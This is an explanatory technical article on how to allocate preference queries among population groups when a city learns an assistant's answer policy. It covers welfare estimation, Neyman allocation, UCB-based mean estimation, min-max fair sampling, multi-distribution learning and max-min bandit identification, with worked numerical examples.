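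*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) shows that the difficulty is mostly near Nash welfare, where α is close to zero. Malfare averages the groups' losses instead of their utilities and gives extra influence to large losses. An error in malfare is never larger than the largest error in a group's loss. Optimizing welfare takes only polynomially more data than optimizing malfare, unless α is close to zero or some group has a tiny weight, in which case it is exponentially harder.

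The sensitivity formula may explain this. When α is negative and the groups have equal weights, w_g cannot exceed M^(1/|α|), however low a group's value is. With three groups (M = 3), this limit is 3 for the harmonic mean (α = −1) but 59,049 at α = −0.1.

These examples are about estimating welfare, which can be much harder than choosing a policy. If 300 answers suggest that a policy's Nash welfare is between 0 and 0.1, and another policy reliably achieves 0.5, the learner can reject the first without knowing its exact welfare. Near-zero values are a serious problem for the decision only when every good policy leaves some group close to zero. The constant that Zhong and colleagues add to all rewards avoids such values but makes the objective more utilitarian.

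### Who can be asked, and what one more answer is worth

Neyman allocation assumes that the learner can choose a group for each query. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, distinguishes three sampling models:

- In joint sampling, every sample contains information about all the groups. The city might show the same pair of responses to a resident, a newcomer and a business owner. Ahmed and Ghasemi's algorithms collect data in this way.
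- In mixture sampling, chance decides which group each sample comes from. If the city asks whoever opens the assistant, and newcomers make up 10% of users, getting 500 answers from newcomers takes about 5,000 queries.
- In conditional sampling, the learner picks a group and draws from it, as with a panel recruited by group.

Only conditional sampling lets the learner choose how to divide the budget among groups. Joint sampling also changes the variance formula, because groups that judge the same prompts may have correlated errors.

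Cousins rejects both equal and population-proportional sampling as general standards of fairness. Suppose two groups have expected utilities of 1 and 10, and the aim is to estimate egalitarian welfare. Once the learner knows the second group's utility to within 9, further answers from that group are useless, so nearly all the effort should go to the first group.

For less extreme objectives, Cousins approximates the value of one more sample by how much it tightens the confidence bound on malfare. Translated to welfare, the gain from asking group g is about

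w_g · ε_g / (2 n_g)

where ε_g is the current margin of error for the group's value. The same sensitivity w_g appears as in the variance calculation, but the resulting allocation is different. A margin of error shrinks with the square root of n_g, so equalizing these gains makes n_g proportional to (w_g σ_g)^(2/3). In the four-group Nash example, the worst-off group would get 44% of the queries instead of 55%. The variance calculation lets independent errors partly cancel, whereas the confidence bound allows for all of them pointing the same way. A learner that wants a low average error should use Neyman's shares, and one that has to certify its choice with confidence bounds should use the more even split.

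Cousins builds this idea into an algorithm called braided progressive sampling. It starts with a sample from each group, predicts how much enlarging each sample would tighten the bound per unit of cost, and extends the most promising sample. It stops when the bounds show that the current choice is close enough to optimal. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the final choice is accurate with high probability, but not that the algorithm needs fewer samples than uniform collection.

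### Learning the noise levels

Neyman's rule requires the noise levels, which the city does not know in advance. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, study how to learn them during collection. Their learner can draw T samples in total from G groups, each with an unknown mean and an unknown noise level σ_g. It wants accurate estimates of all the means, and it measures inaccuracy by the p-norm of their variances:

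( Σ_g (σ_g² / n_g)^p )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the sum of the variances. A larger p gives more weight to the largest variance, and at p = ∞ only the largest one counts. If the noise levels were known, the best n_g would be proportional to σ_g^(2p/(p+1)). The next table applies this formula to 3,000 samples split among three groups, two with noise 1 and one with noise 2.

| Norm | n_g proportional to | Each group with noise 1 | Group with noise 2 |
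|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | σ_g (Neyman) | 750 | 1,500 |
| p = 2 | σ_g^(4/3) | 664 | 1,672 |
| p = ∞ | σ_g² | 500 | 2,000 |

The infinite norm prioritizes the group whose mean is hardest to estimate, which may not be the worst-off group. Under egalitarian welfare, a learner that had identified the group with the lowest value would send it every query. The infinite norm is more useful earlier, when any group might turn out to be worst off.

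Their algorithm, Variance-UCB, uses upper confidence bounds (UCBs) on the noise levels. After an initial sample from each group, it repeats these steps:

1. For each group, it computes an upper confidence bound U_g on σ_g. For normally distributed data, U_g is the estimated noise multiplied by 1 + √(3 log T / n_g) + 3 log T / n_g.
2. It computes U_g^(2p/(p+1)) / n_g for each group. This score is high for groups that are noisy, or might be, and have given few samples.
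3. It draws one sample from the group with the highest score.
4. It updates that group's mean, noise estimate and sample count.

With T = 3,000, the upper bound is 2.7 times the estimated noise after 30 samples from a group and 1.18 times after 1,000. The wide early margin keeps the algorithm from undersampling a group because its first few samples happened to be similar. As the margins shrink, the scores become nearly equal across groups, so the sample counts end up close to the best allocation.

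Aznag and colleagues measure regret as the percentage by which the final inaccuracy exceeds that of the best allocation with known noise. For normally distributed data, the leading terms of their bounds are

- 2√3 · √(G log T / T) for the infinite norm, in the worst case
- 43 p · G log T / T for finite norms

The second bound, for p = 1, shrinks much faster as the number of samples grows, but its large constant makes it looser at small budgets. With three groups and 3,000 samples, the bounds are about 31% for the infinite norm and 34% for p = 1. With 30,000 samples, they are about 11% and 4%. A table in the paper lists 960 samples as enough for a 10% guarantee with three groups under the infinite norm, but the bound requires about 38,000.

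The difference in rates comes from the shape of the objective. Suppose that in the three-group example the noisy group gets 10% fewer samples than it should, and the other two groups split those samples. Under p = 1, the total variance rises by 1%, because the objective is flat around its minimum and the gain for the other groups offsets most of the loss. Under the infinite norm, the largest variance rises by 11%. Estimating Nash or utilitarian welfare is more like the p = 1 case, so a roughly correct allocation is good enough.

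Uniform collection ignores the noise levels estimated from the samples, so its percentage disadvantage stays the same however large the budget is. In the three-group example, its largest variance is always twice the optimal value and its total variance is 12.5% above optimal.

### How much must learning the noise cost?

Carpentier and Munos study the case closest to estimating welfare, where the weights are known and the noise levels are not. Their algorithm, MC-UCB, also uses upper confidence bounds. With K strata and n samples, the variance of its estimate exceeds the best possible by order K^(1/3) n^(−4/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from those factors. Since the best variance shrinks as 1/n, the relative excess is of order (K/n)^(1/3), which is 10% for three groups and 3,000 samples if constants are also ignored.

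This rate is slower than the finite-norm rate of Aznag and colleagues, but the two results do not conflict. Carpentier and Munos cover the hardest problem for each budget, which may include strata with almost no noise. The constant in Aznag and colleagues' fast rate for general data grows without limit as any group's noise approaches zero, though this does not happen for normally distributed data.

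For the infinite norm, Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, prove a lower bound that applies to much more general data. For fixed noise levels and d groups, the relative regret cannot shrink faster than the order of √(d/T). The constant depends on two properties of the problem:

- The first is how evenly the noise is spread. Equal noise levels are hardest, because every group could turn out to have the largest variance.
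- The second is how visible a change in noise is in the data. When a small change in variance barely alters the distribution of samples, the learner needs more of them to detect it.

Variance-UCB matches this lower bound up to a factor of √(log T) when the noise is spread fairly evenly, but the gap is wider when one group is much noisier than the others. For three groups with normally distributed data, changing the noise levels from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 1 and 10 reduces the lower bound by a factor of almost six but the upper bound by only about a third. Aznag and colleagues think the upper bound is too loose here. A few samples should be enough to show that two of the groups need little sampling, and the current proof does not use this.

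The lower bound applies only to the worst-estimated group. It does not limit how quickly an algorithm can approach the best allocation for a smooth objective such as Nash welfare, and it does not establish whether the learner picks the right policy.

### What changes with unknown sensitivities and pairwise answers

Variance-UCB weights all groups equally, while MC-UCB uses fixed, known weights. In the welfare problem, the weights are the sensitivities, which depend on the group values being estimated. They also differ between policies, and it isn't known in advance which policies will be close competitors.

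Moderate mistakes about sensitivity increase the variance only slightly. In the four-group Nash example, suppose the learner estimates the worst-off group's value at 0.3 instead of 0.2. Dividing the budget by that estimate puts the variance 4% above the optimum, compared with 47% for uniform collection. If the estimate is 0.8, the group gets too few queries and the variance is 56% above the optimum, which is worse than uniform collection. Such an error can also persist, because a group that looks well off gets few queries, leaving little data to correct the estimate.

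One remedy is to extend the optimism of Variance-UCB from noise to sensitivity. The learner would use each group's lowest plausible value, and hence its highest plausible sensitivity, until the data rule it out. But if the worst-off group's lowest plausible value is 0.05, using that value also puts the variance 56% above the optimum, this time because the other three groups get too few queries. The guarantees for Variance-UCB and MC-UCB don't cover such a rule. A minimum number of queries for every group would be a sensible safeguard.

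A more basic problem is that Variance-UCB requires samples that directly measure the quantity of interest, whereas a pairwise comparison gives only a yes-or-no answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if P is the chance of preferring the better response, the standard deviation of one answer is √(P(1 − P)). But when the observed frequency is converted into a reward gap, the estimate's noise per comparison is 1/√(P(1 − P)).

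| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better response | Noise in one answer | Noise in the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.21 | 4.7 |

A group whose answers vary more gives a less uncertain estimate of its reward gap from the same number of queries. Suppose one group is evenly split on a pair and another has a reward gap of 3. Variance-UCB with p = 1, applied to the raw answers, would query the first group about 2.4 times as often as the second. To estimate the reward gaps, the learner should instead query the second group more often. It should therefore apply the rule to the uncertainty in each group's estimated value rather than to the variance of its answers.

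The confidence bound also needs to change, because the bound for normally distributed data is a multiple of the estimated noise. If a group's first few yes-or-no answers are identical, both the estimate and the bound are zero, and the algorithm would then never query that group again. Aznag and colleagues' bound for sub-Gaussian data, a class that includes yes-or-no answers, avoids this by adding a margin to the estimate instead of multiplying it.

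Even with these changes, a group's noise varies with the pair of responses shown and with how much the answer reveals about the policies still under consideration. If the groups share patterns, as in Zhong and colleagues' model, one group's answers also reduce the errors for others, so the sum of separate variances no longer describes the problem. The learner therefore has to choose the group and the pair of responses together.

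## Does it help to sample the worst-served group?

A simpler rule takes the next example from the group on which the current model has the highest loss. Unlike the variance rules, it doesn't need estimates of every group's sensitivity and noise. The rule comes from classification, where a model predicts labels and the loss is a penalty for bad predictions. For a loan applicant or a patient, a wrong prediction is itself the harm, so the worst-predicted group is also the worst-served one. In the city's case these can be different groups, because the learner predicts people's answers only as a step towards choosing a policy.

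### Training on the group with the highest loss

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, turn the rule into a training method that makes the highest group loss as low as possible. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a comparison set of labelled examples from each group.
2. Measure the current model's average loss on every comparison set, and pick the group with the highest.
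3. Draw one new labelled example from that group.
4. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on this example. If they leave the allowed region, move them back to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the average of the parameters over all T rounds.

The guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. On average over the random draws,

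worst-group loss ≤ lowest achievable worst-group loss + W·L/√T + 2R

Here W is the greatest distance the parameters can move from their starting point, L is the steepest slope of any group's loss, and R is an upper bound on the error in the losses measured on the comparison sets.

The proof uses the fact that the chosen group always has the highest measured loss, so a low average loss on the chosen examples implies a low worst-group loss. Gradient descent keeps that average within W·L/√T of what any fixed model would achieve on the same examples. The min-max solution is one such model, and its average loss on any mix of groups is at most its worst-group loss.

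The first error term does not depend on the number of groups, but R does, because every group needs a comparison set and the smallest one determines R. These sets also use up the budget. If the city held back 500 comparisons per group, it would have only 1,500 of its 3,000 left to allocate. Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023), in *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*, list a later method for convex problems with an error of order √((B² + k)/T), where k is the number of groups and B is the width of the parameter region. That rate has a matching lower bound, so the error does depend on the number of groups.

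Abernethy and colleagues also give an accelerated version. It keeps a weight for every group, multiplies each weight by e^(γ × the group's loss) in every round, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then computes the slope of the weighted loss over the whole dataset and takes a step based on twice this slope minus the previous one. With g groups, the error on the training data is at most 2·W·L·√(log g)/T. Each round is a pass over data the learner already has, so the faster rate saves computing time but no queries. The published proof compares slopes at a single model, whereas the algorithm uses slopes from successive models. The proof therefore seems to need an extra assumption that the slope changes smoothly, which holds for logistic loss.

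In tests on two datasets of about 1,900 records each, one on drug use and one on crime, the worst group's loss fell during training while the other groups' losses typically rose. On 101,766 hospital records, the method predicted readmission better than ordinary training did for the two oldest age groups, including on patients held out from training. It performed about as well as two earlier min-max methods that fully retrain the model in every round. These tests show that the method finds a min-max solution. They don't show that it needs fewer labels than uniform collection, because they all reused existing records and the baseline was ordinary training on the pooled data.

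### Optimistic sampling

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, study a learner that can collect a fixed number of labelled examples. The learner chooses which group each example comes from, then fits one classifier to all of them.

The main illustration from Shekhar and colleagues has two groups and two features. Each group contains two classes of points, which the classifier must separate with a straight line. The centres of the classes are 5.7 standard deviations apart in the easier group and 2.8 in the harder one. The ideal lines for the two groups are perpendicular, so a shared line must be a compromise. The researchers trained logistic regression on 1,001 mixes of the two groups, and the lower of the two groups' accuracies was highest when about 23% of the examples came from the easier group. The best compromise classifies about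 90% of each group correctly.

Even with unlimited data, the best share for the easier group is 20%, so sampling error is not the main reason for this uneven mix. The shares matter because the classifier pools the examples, which means a group's share determines how much it influences the classifier. This reason for uneven sampling disappears when the learner keeps the city's groups separate.

The best mix is unknown in advance, and the algorithm searches for it in these steps:

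1. Draw two examples from each group. Put one in a shared training set and the other in a validation set for that group, then train a classifier.
2. In round t, check whether any group has fewer than t^ξ training examples, where ξ is a number between 0 and 1. If so, choose the group with the fewest. With ξ = 0.5, this forces at least about 32 examples per group by round 1,000.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper confidence bound on each group's loss and choose the group with the highest bound. The bound adds two margins to the validation loss, one for the limited validation data and one for the limited training data.
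4. Draw two more examples from the chosen group, one for each set, and retrain the classifier.

The forced exploration in step 2 protects a group whose first few examples happened to look easy. In 100 simulated runs, a greedy version without exploration or margins often settled on a wrong mix, while the optimistic algorithm approached the correct mix.

The guarantee rests on three main assumptions. First, increasing a group's share of the training data must reduce its loss. Second, the best classifier for any one group must have a lower loss on that group than on any other. Third, a classifier that is nearly optimal for a mix of groups must do nearly as well on each of them as the optimal classifier does. The first two imply that exactly one mix minimizes the worst-served group's loss, and that this mix gives all groups the same loss. Abernethy and colleagues object that the second assumption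 often fails in practice, for example when one group is much harder to classify than the rest.

If the assumptions hold and the budget n is large enough, the worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable one by an amount of order

(m·C / π_min^1.5) · √(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of groups, π_min is the smallest share in the best mix, and C is a constant from the third assumption. The classifier's complexity d is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way.

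Shekhar and colleagues prove that no adaptive scheme can make the error fall faster than 1/√n in general. They construct two mirror-image problems that differ in which of two groups is slightly harder. If the difference in difficulty is of order 1/√n, the learner cannot reliably tell from n examples which problem it faces, and every mix of the two groups is wrong for at least one of the problems. The upper and lower bounds on the error therefore shrink at the same rate in n, apart from logarithmic factors.

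The next table gives the lowest test accuracy of any group. "As found" means sampling in the dataset's natural proportions. UTKFace contains photographs of faces from five ethnic groups. In FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the groups are pairs of similar objects, such as T-shirts and shirts. Adult contains income records, and German contains credit records.

| Dataset | Optimistic | Greedy | Uniform | As found |
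|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Adult | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| German | 72.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

On FashionMNIST, optimistic sampling cut the worst group's error from 10.7% to 6.4%. The gain on the Adult dataset was tiny, and results on the German dataset varied by over 3 points between runs. For the three image datasets, Shekhar and colleagues used neural networks, drew examples in batches of 50 and updated the previous model instead of retraining it, so the guarantee does not cover those results. A human panel would also need batches, because its members cannot wait for retraining after every answer.

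### A game between a learner and an adversary

Theorists call the general problem multi-distribution learning. There are k groups, each with its own distribution of examples, and the learner wants one model whose worst-group loss is within ε of the lowest possible. Algorithms for this problem simulate a game. The learner chooses a model, and an imaginary adversary puts weights on the groups to make the weighted loss as large as possible. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, describes the standard version:

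1. The adversary starts with equal weights.
2. The learner draws examples from the groups in proportion to the weights and fits a model to them.
3. The learner measures this model's loss on every group, and the adversary increases the weights of the groups with high losses.
4. After many rounds, the learner keeps all the models and picks one at random for each prediction.

Sampling only the worst-served group is an extreme form of this game, in which the adversary puts all the weight on one group at a time. If the weights change gradually instead, a misleading measurement in a single round has less effect.

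Learning each group separately takes about dk/ε² examples. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, note that min-max learning from a dataset collected in advance also requires on the order of dk/ε² examples. They asked whether adaptive sampling could reduce this to about (d + k)/ε², which would match the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that it can, again up to logarithmic factors. Peng independently proved almost the same rate, with a slightly larger extra factor. In the (d + k)/ε² rate, the d term covers the examples needed to learn one model, and the k term covers those needed to measure its loss on every group.

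The standard game needs far more examples, about (d + k)/ε⁴, because it runs for about 1/ε² rounds and draws new examples in each. Zhang and colleagues reuse examples from earlier rounds. Peng first discards models with uneven losses across groups, so that the game needs fewer rounds.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 100 and ε = 0.05, separate learning takes 120,000 examples for three groups and adaptive learning takes 41,200. For 50 groups, the figures are 2 million and 60,000. The saving cannot exceed a factor of k, so the city could gain a factor of three at most, and the omitted constants and logarithms could cancel that gain. The saving also depends on choosing randomly between models. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the learner must return a single model from the original class, some problems again require about dk/ε² examples.

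These results carry over poorly to groups that disagree. If newcomers always prefer the response that business owners reject, no shared predictor can be right more than half the time for both groups. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) describes an earlier result for groups that follow several different classifiers with almost no errors. With m classifiers among k groups, the number of samples needed is of order (md + k)/ε. When every group has its own classifier, m equals k, and learning the groups together no longer reduces the number of samples. A reduction then requires preferences to share some other structure, such as the common patterns in Zhong and colleagues' reward model.

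Noise can remove the saving even when all groups share the same best classifier. If a quarter of the labels in every group are wrong at random, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet prove that adaptive learning needs at least the order of

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. When d is below 1/ε, this is of order dk/ε, no better than learning each group separately. The cost comes from checking whether the remaining errors are noise or mistakes by the model. Telling an error rate η from η + ε takes about (η + ε)/ε² examples. With ε = 0.05, that is 120 examples per group when η is 25%, but only 20 when there is no noise.

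### High loss that more answers cannot cure

Worst-group sampling relies on more data reducing a high loss, but with preference data, much of the loss may be permanent. Even a model that predicts the true Bradley-Terry probabilities has an average log loss of 0.69 on a pair that splits a group evenly, compared with 0.19 on a pair with a reward gap of 3. If 60% of a group always prefer one response and 40% always prefer the other, the average loss cannot fall below 0.67 however many members are queried, unless the model can distinguish the two subgroups.

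Careless answers also keep the loss high. Separate noise parameters for annotators, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes, can make the model discount these answers when it estimates rewards, but the answers remain unpredictable. A rule that queries the group with the highest raw loss would therefore keep querying the careless group.

Shekhar and colleagues found this problem in the Adult data, where logistic regression reaches only about 80.5% accuracy for white men, even when trained on them alone. Adaptive sampling keeps drawing more white men because they are the worst-predicted group, but the extra examples help little. In a simulation of the same situation, the researchers added a term to the score that rises when a group's accuracy has been improving. The worst group's accuracy stayed about the same, and the other group's rose by 4 points because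 the learner stopped wasting examples on the worst group.

Another remedy is to mix average loss with worst-group loss. Abernethy and colleagues do this by sampling from the whole population in a fraction p of the rounds. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to language models trained on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its objective gives weight χ to the largest group loss and 1 − χ to the average. Both methods limit the influence of a noisy group, but neither distinguishes high loss caused by noise from high loss caused by a lack of data.

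Subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove is more precise. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, train a medical model to minimize the largest excess loss of any group, meaning the gap between the group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for it. They estimate the lowest achievable loss by training models on part of the group's data and testing them on the rest, then lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, also minimize the worst group's regret instead of its raw loss.

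Excess loss is a better training objective, but it may not help much in choosing which group to query. If each group has its own correctly specified model with d parameters, the expected excess log loss after n answers is about d/(2n) by standard large-sample theory, regardless of the noise level. Always querying the group with the largest expected excess loss would then query every group equally often, as uniform collection does.

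### Low loss is not high welfare

A model can predict a group's answers almost perfectly while the policy serves that group badly. For example, if newcomers nearly always reject full legal detail, their answers are easy to predict, but a policy of giving full legal detail still serves them badly.

Predictable answers can also fail to show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of newcomers slightly prefer response A, with utilities of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, while 40% strongly prefer B, with utilities of 0 for A and 1 for B. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, but the average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. Even a model that predicted every individual's answer correctly could not learn from those answers that B is better on average.

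Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, analyse this problem for groups whose members have different utilities between 0 and 1. Each person answers one comparison and follows a Bradley-Terry model in which β multiplies the difference in utility, so a higher β makes answers more predictable. In the worst case, even with unlimited data, the best achievable welfare exceeds the welfare that a learner can guarantee by a factor of

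(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

This factor is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. Noisier answers allow a better guarantee in the long run because how often people make "mistakes" shows how strong their preferences are. The factor can be much closer to 1 when members of a group share a favourite response. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm achieves the worst-case factor for every group at once, but it can give different groups different policies, which the city cannot do.

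The worst-predicted group may also have little influence on the decision. Suppose the city is choosing between policies A and B under utilitarian welfare, and all groups' rewards are in the same unit. Newcomers prefer A by 3, business owners prefer B by 2.5, and long-time residents are indifferent, so A is better by 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Each group has answered 100 comparisons between the two policies' responses. The table shows each group's lowest possible log loss and its contribution to the variance of the estimated welfare difference.

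| Group | Lowest possible log loss | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.69 | 10% |
| Newcomers | 0.19 | 55% |
| Business owners | 0.27 | 35% |

Residents have by far the highest loss, so worst-group sampling would send them every further query. But the learner already knows that their preference is weak. It is much less certain about the size of the two strong, opposing preferences, which decide the matter. A normal approximation gives these chances of choosing the wrong policy after 300 more comparisons:

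| Who answers the next 300 comparisons | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 22% |
| 300 residents | 21% |
| 100 from each group | 13% |
| 150 newcomers and 150 business owners | 12% |

Uniform collection does much better here than worst-group sampling, and almost as well as asking only the two groups with strong preferences. Residents would become worth asking once the learner had measured the other two gaps more accurately. Neyman allocation would give them about 114 of the 600 total comparisons (19%), slightly more than the 100 they have already answered.

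## How can one find the policy that is best for its worst-off group?

If there are only a few candidate policies, the city can directly measure how well each one serves each group instead of predicting people's answers. Suppose the city has three policies and judges them by egalitarian welfare. The table shows the true group values, which the city does not know.

| Policy | Newcomers | Residents | Business owners | Lowest value |
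|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Policy A is best. We assume for now that people score the policies they try, that a group's average score for a policy equals the group value, and that all groups use the same scale.

Finding this policy is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a noisy reward. Here each arm is a policy-group pair, one cell of the table. *Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) studies how to find the set of arms whose worst arm has the highest average reward. The paper calls these sets "groups", but "bundles" avoids confusion with groups of people. Each policy is a bundle of three arms, one per group, and the best bundle is the policy with the highest egalitarian welfare.

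Finding the worst-off group under each policy before comparing those groups can waste many queries. Under policy C, the values for newcomers and residents differ by only 0.05, so it takes many scores to tell which group is worse off. The city can reject C without knowing this if it shows that either value is below 0.6.

Accepting a policy is harder than rejecting one. The city can rule out B or C by finding a single dissatisfied group, but to accept A it must check all three groups, since any of them might be badly served.

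### Eliminating groups and policies

Wang and Scarlett's algorithm uses confidence bounds to drop cells that no longer matter:

1. Collect one more score for every remaining cell and update its confidence bounds.
2. Within each policy, stop querying any group whose lower bound is above another group's upper bound. It cannot be the worst-off group under that policy.
3. Drop a policy if one of its groups has an upper bound below every lower bound of another policy. That group is worse off than anyone under the other policy.
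4. Repeat until one policy remains.

The number of scores that a cell needs is proportional to 1/Δ², apart from a logarithmic factor. If no two policies share a cell, Δ is the largest of three gaps:

- the gap between the cell's value and the lowest value under the same policy
- the gap between the lowest value under the best policy and the lowest value under the cell's policy
- the gap between the lowest values of the best and second-best policies

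Wang and Scarlett also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that picks the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem of this kind. Let v₁ be the lowest value under the best policy, v₂ the lowest under the second-best, and v_k the lowest under policy k. The expected number of scores is then at least

(log(1/(2.4δ)) / C) · [ Σ_g 1/(V_g(best) − v₂)² + Σ_k 1/(v₁ − v_k)² ]

where the first sum covers every group under the best policy, the second covers the other policies, and C depends on the noise. The two sums reflect the asymmetry, with one term for every group under the accepted policy but only one for each rejected policy. In the example, they correspond to five checks.

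| Check | Gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' value under A is above 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Residents' value under A is above 0.5 | 0.2 | 25 |
| Business owners' value under A is above 0.5 | 0.3 | 11 |
| Newcomers' value under B is below 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Newcomers' value under C is below 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 |

The total is about 242 units. Measuring all nine cells as precisely as the hardest check requires would take 900, or 3.7 times as many. These figures exclude constants and the measurements needed to find out which cells matter. For the elimination algorithm, the corresponding sum is 442 units, mainly because it queries residents about A and C for longer than necessary.

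The constants in the algorithm's guarantee are very large. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, the lower bound is about 257 scores, while the guarantee requires about 292,000. Wang and Scarlett used narrower confidence bounds in their experiments, which had 100 arms in 10 bundles, and the algorithm still never chose the wrong bundle. Starting by finding each bundle's worst arm took considerably more samples, and a larger gap between the best bundles did not seem to help.

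Their second algorithm, adapted from a method called StableOpt, compares each policy's lowest upper bound across groups and picks the policy for which it is highest. It then queries the group with the lowest lower bound under that policy. After T scores on n cells, its egalitarian welfare regret is at most of order √(n/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Equal allocation has a guarantee of the same order, so this worst-case result does not show a benefit from adaptive allocation. But in the experiments, StableOpt's regret fell faster than the elimination algorithm's, probably because it queried promising policies sooner.

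### How many answers does it take in practice?

The five checks treat errors separately, but the scores could overrate A and underrate C at the same time. Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen (2016), in *Maximin Action Identification*, allow for such combinations in a lower bound for two policies and two groups. For each way of dividing the queries, they find the set of values that would be hardest to rule out among those that would make the other policy best. The best division makes this hardest set as easy to rule out as possible.

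For the city's three policies with equal, normally distributed noise, the same calculation gives 447 units for the best allocation and 1,800 for equal allocation. Both figures are higher than before, but the first is still about a quarter of the second. The best allocation sends about 91% of the queries to newcomers, who are worst off under all three policies.

Garivier and colleagues developed their methods for games in which one player picks a move and an opponent gives the most damaging reply. The moves correspond to policies and the replies to groups. Each sample is a win or a loss, like a yes-or-no answer, so their experiments give a better idea of how many answers a city might need. The next table shows the win probabilities in one experiment and the average number of samples that their fastest method, M-Chernoff, drew from each cell.

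| Policy | Win probabilities | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 367, 131, 67 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 | 333, 156, 18 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.52 | 129, 31, 17 |

With a gap of 0.1 between the best two policies, as in the city's example, the method takes about 1,250 samples in total for a target error rate of 10%. This is well within the city's budget of 3,000. However, the method stopped earlier than the theory allows, and Garivier and colleagues do not prove a bound on its sample size.

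They also measured how many extra samples it takes to identify the worst-off group when this isn't needed. With values of 0.4 and 0.5 under one policy and 0.3 and 0.35 under the other, their method took about 1,820 samples. A standard method that uses the same type of confidence bound but looks for the single worst cell took about 6,260. When they changed 0.35 to 0.6, which made the worst cell easy to identify, both methods took about 1,580.

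### Which cells need continued attention?

*Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection* (Li, Wan and Hong, 2025) proves a more general version of the asymmetry. The paper studies how to find the option with the best worst-case performance across several scenarios, which here correspond to groups. With k policies and m groups, any method that is certain to find the best policy as its budget grows must keep sampling at least k + m − 1 of the km cells. These include every group under the best policy and at least one group under each of the others. That is five of the nine cells for the city, and 14 of 50 with 10 policies and 5 groups.

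A simple procedure reaches this minimum. After one score from every cell, it repeats the following steps:

1. Find the group that currently looks worst off under each policy, and the policy whose worst-off group looks best.
2. Collect a score from every group for that leading policy.
3. For each other policy, collect a score only from the group that looks worst off.

At the end, the procedure chooses the policy that led most often. If the best policy looks worse than it is, step 3 collects more scores from the group responsible. If an inferior policy takes the lead because it looks better than it is, step 2 tests it on every group. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the budget grows, and in their simulations it fell much faster than under equal allocation.

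The procedure may keep querying a group about an inferior policy even if that group is not the worst off under that policy. If newcomers' first few scores for C happened to be high, the procedure might query residents instead, and their value of 0.55 would also be enough to reject C.

Correlated noise also affects how often the best policy is chosen. In the simulations, correct choices became more common when different policies shared the same random variation within a scenario, because it partly cancelled out when the policies were compared. Correct choices became less common when the scenarios for one policy shared random variation, because all of that policy's scores could then be too high together. This suggests that the city should test all three policies on the same newcomers and prompts, but be careful about using the same prompts for every group.

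The best way to sample also depends on whether a policy will pass or fail. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how to test whether the lowest of several averages is below a known threshold. The city would face this problem if it had a policy whose worst-off group had a value of 0.5 and wanted to know whether a new policy left any group below that level. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the best sampling pattern is very different when the true minimum is below the threshold and when it is above. Two standard methods are each optimal in only one of these cases. Their method, Murphy Sampling, is optimal in both, even though it always chooses what to sample as if the minimum were below the threshold.

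### Fairness as a constraint

A city may prefer to maximize average welfare while guaranteeing every group a minimum, an objective that Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026) study in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*. Their algorithm estimates the ideal division of queries, moves towards it as scores arrive, and matches their lower bound as the allowed error probability approaches zero.

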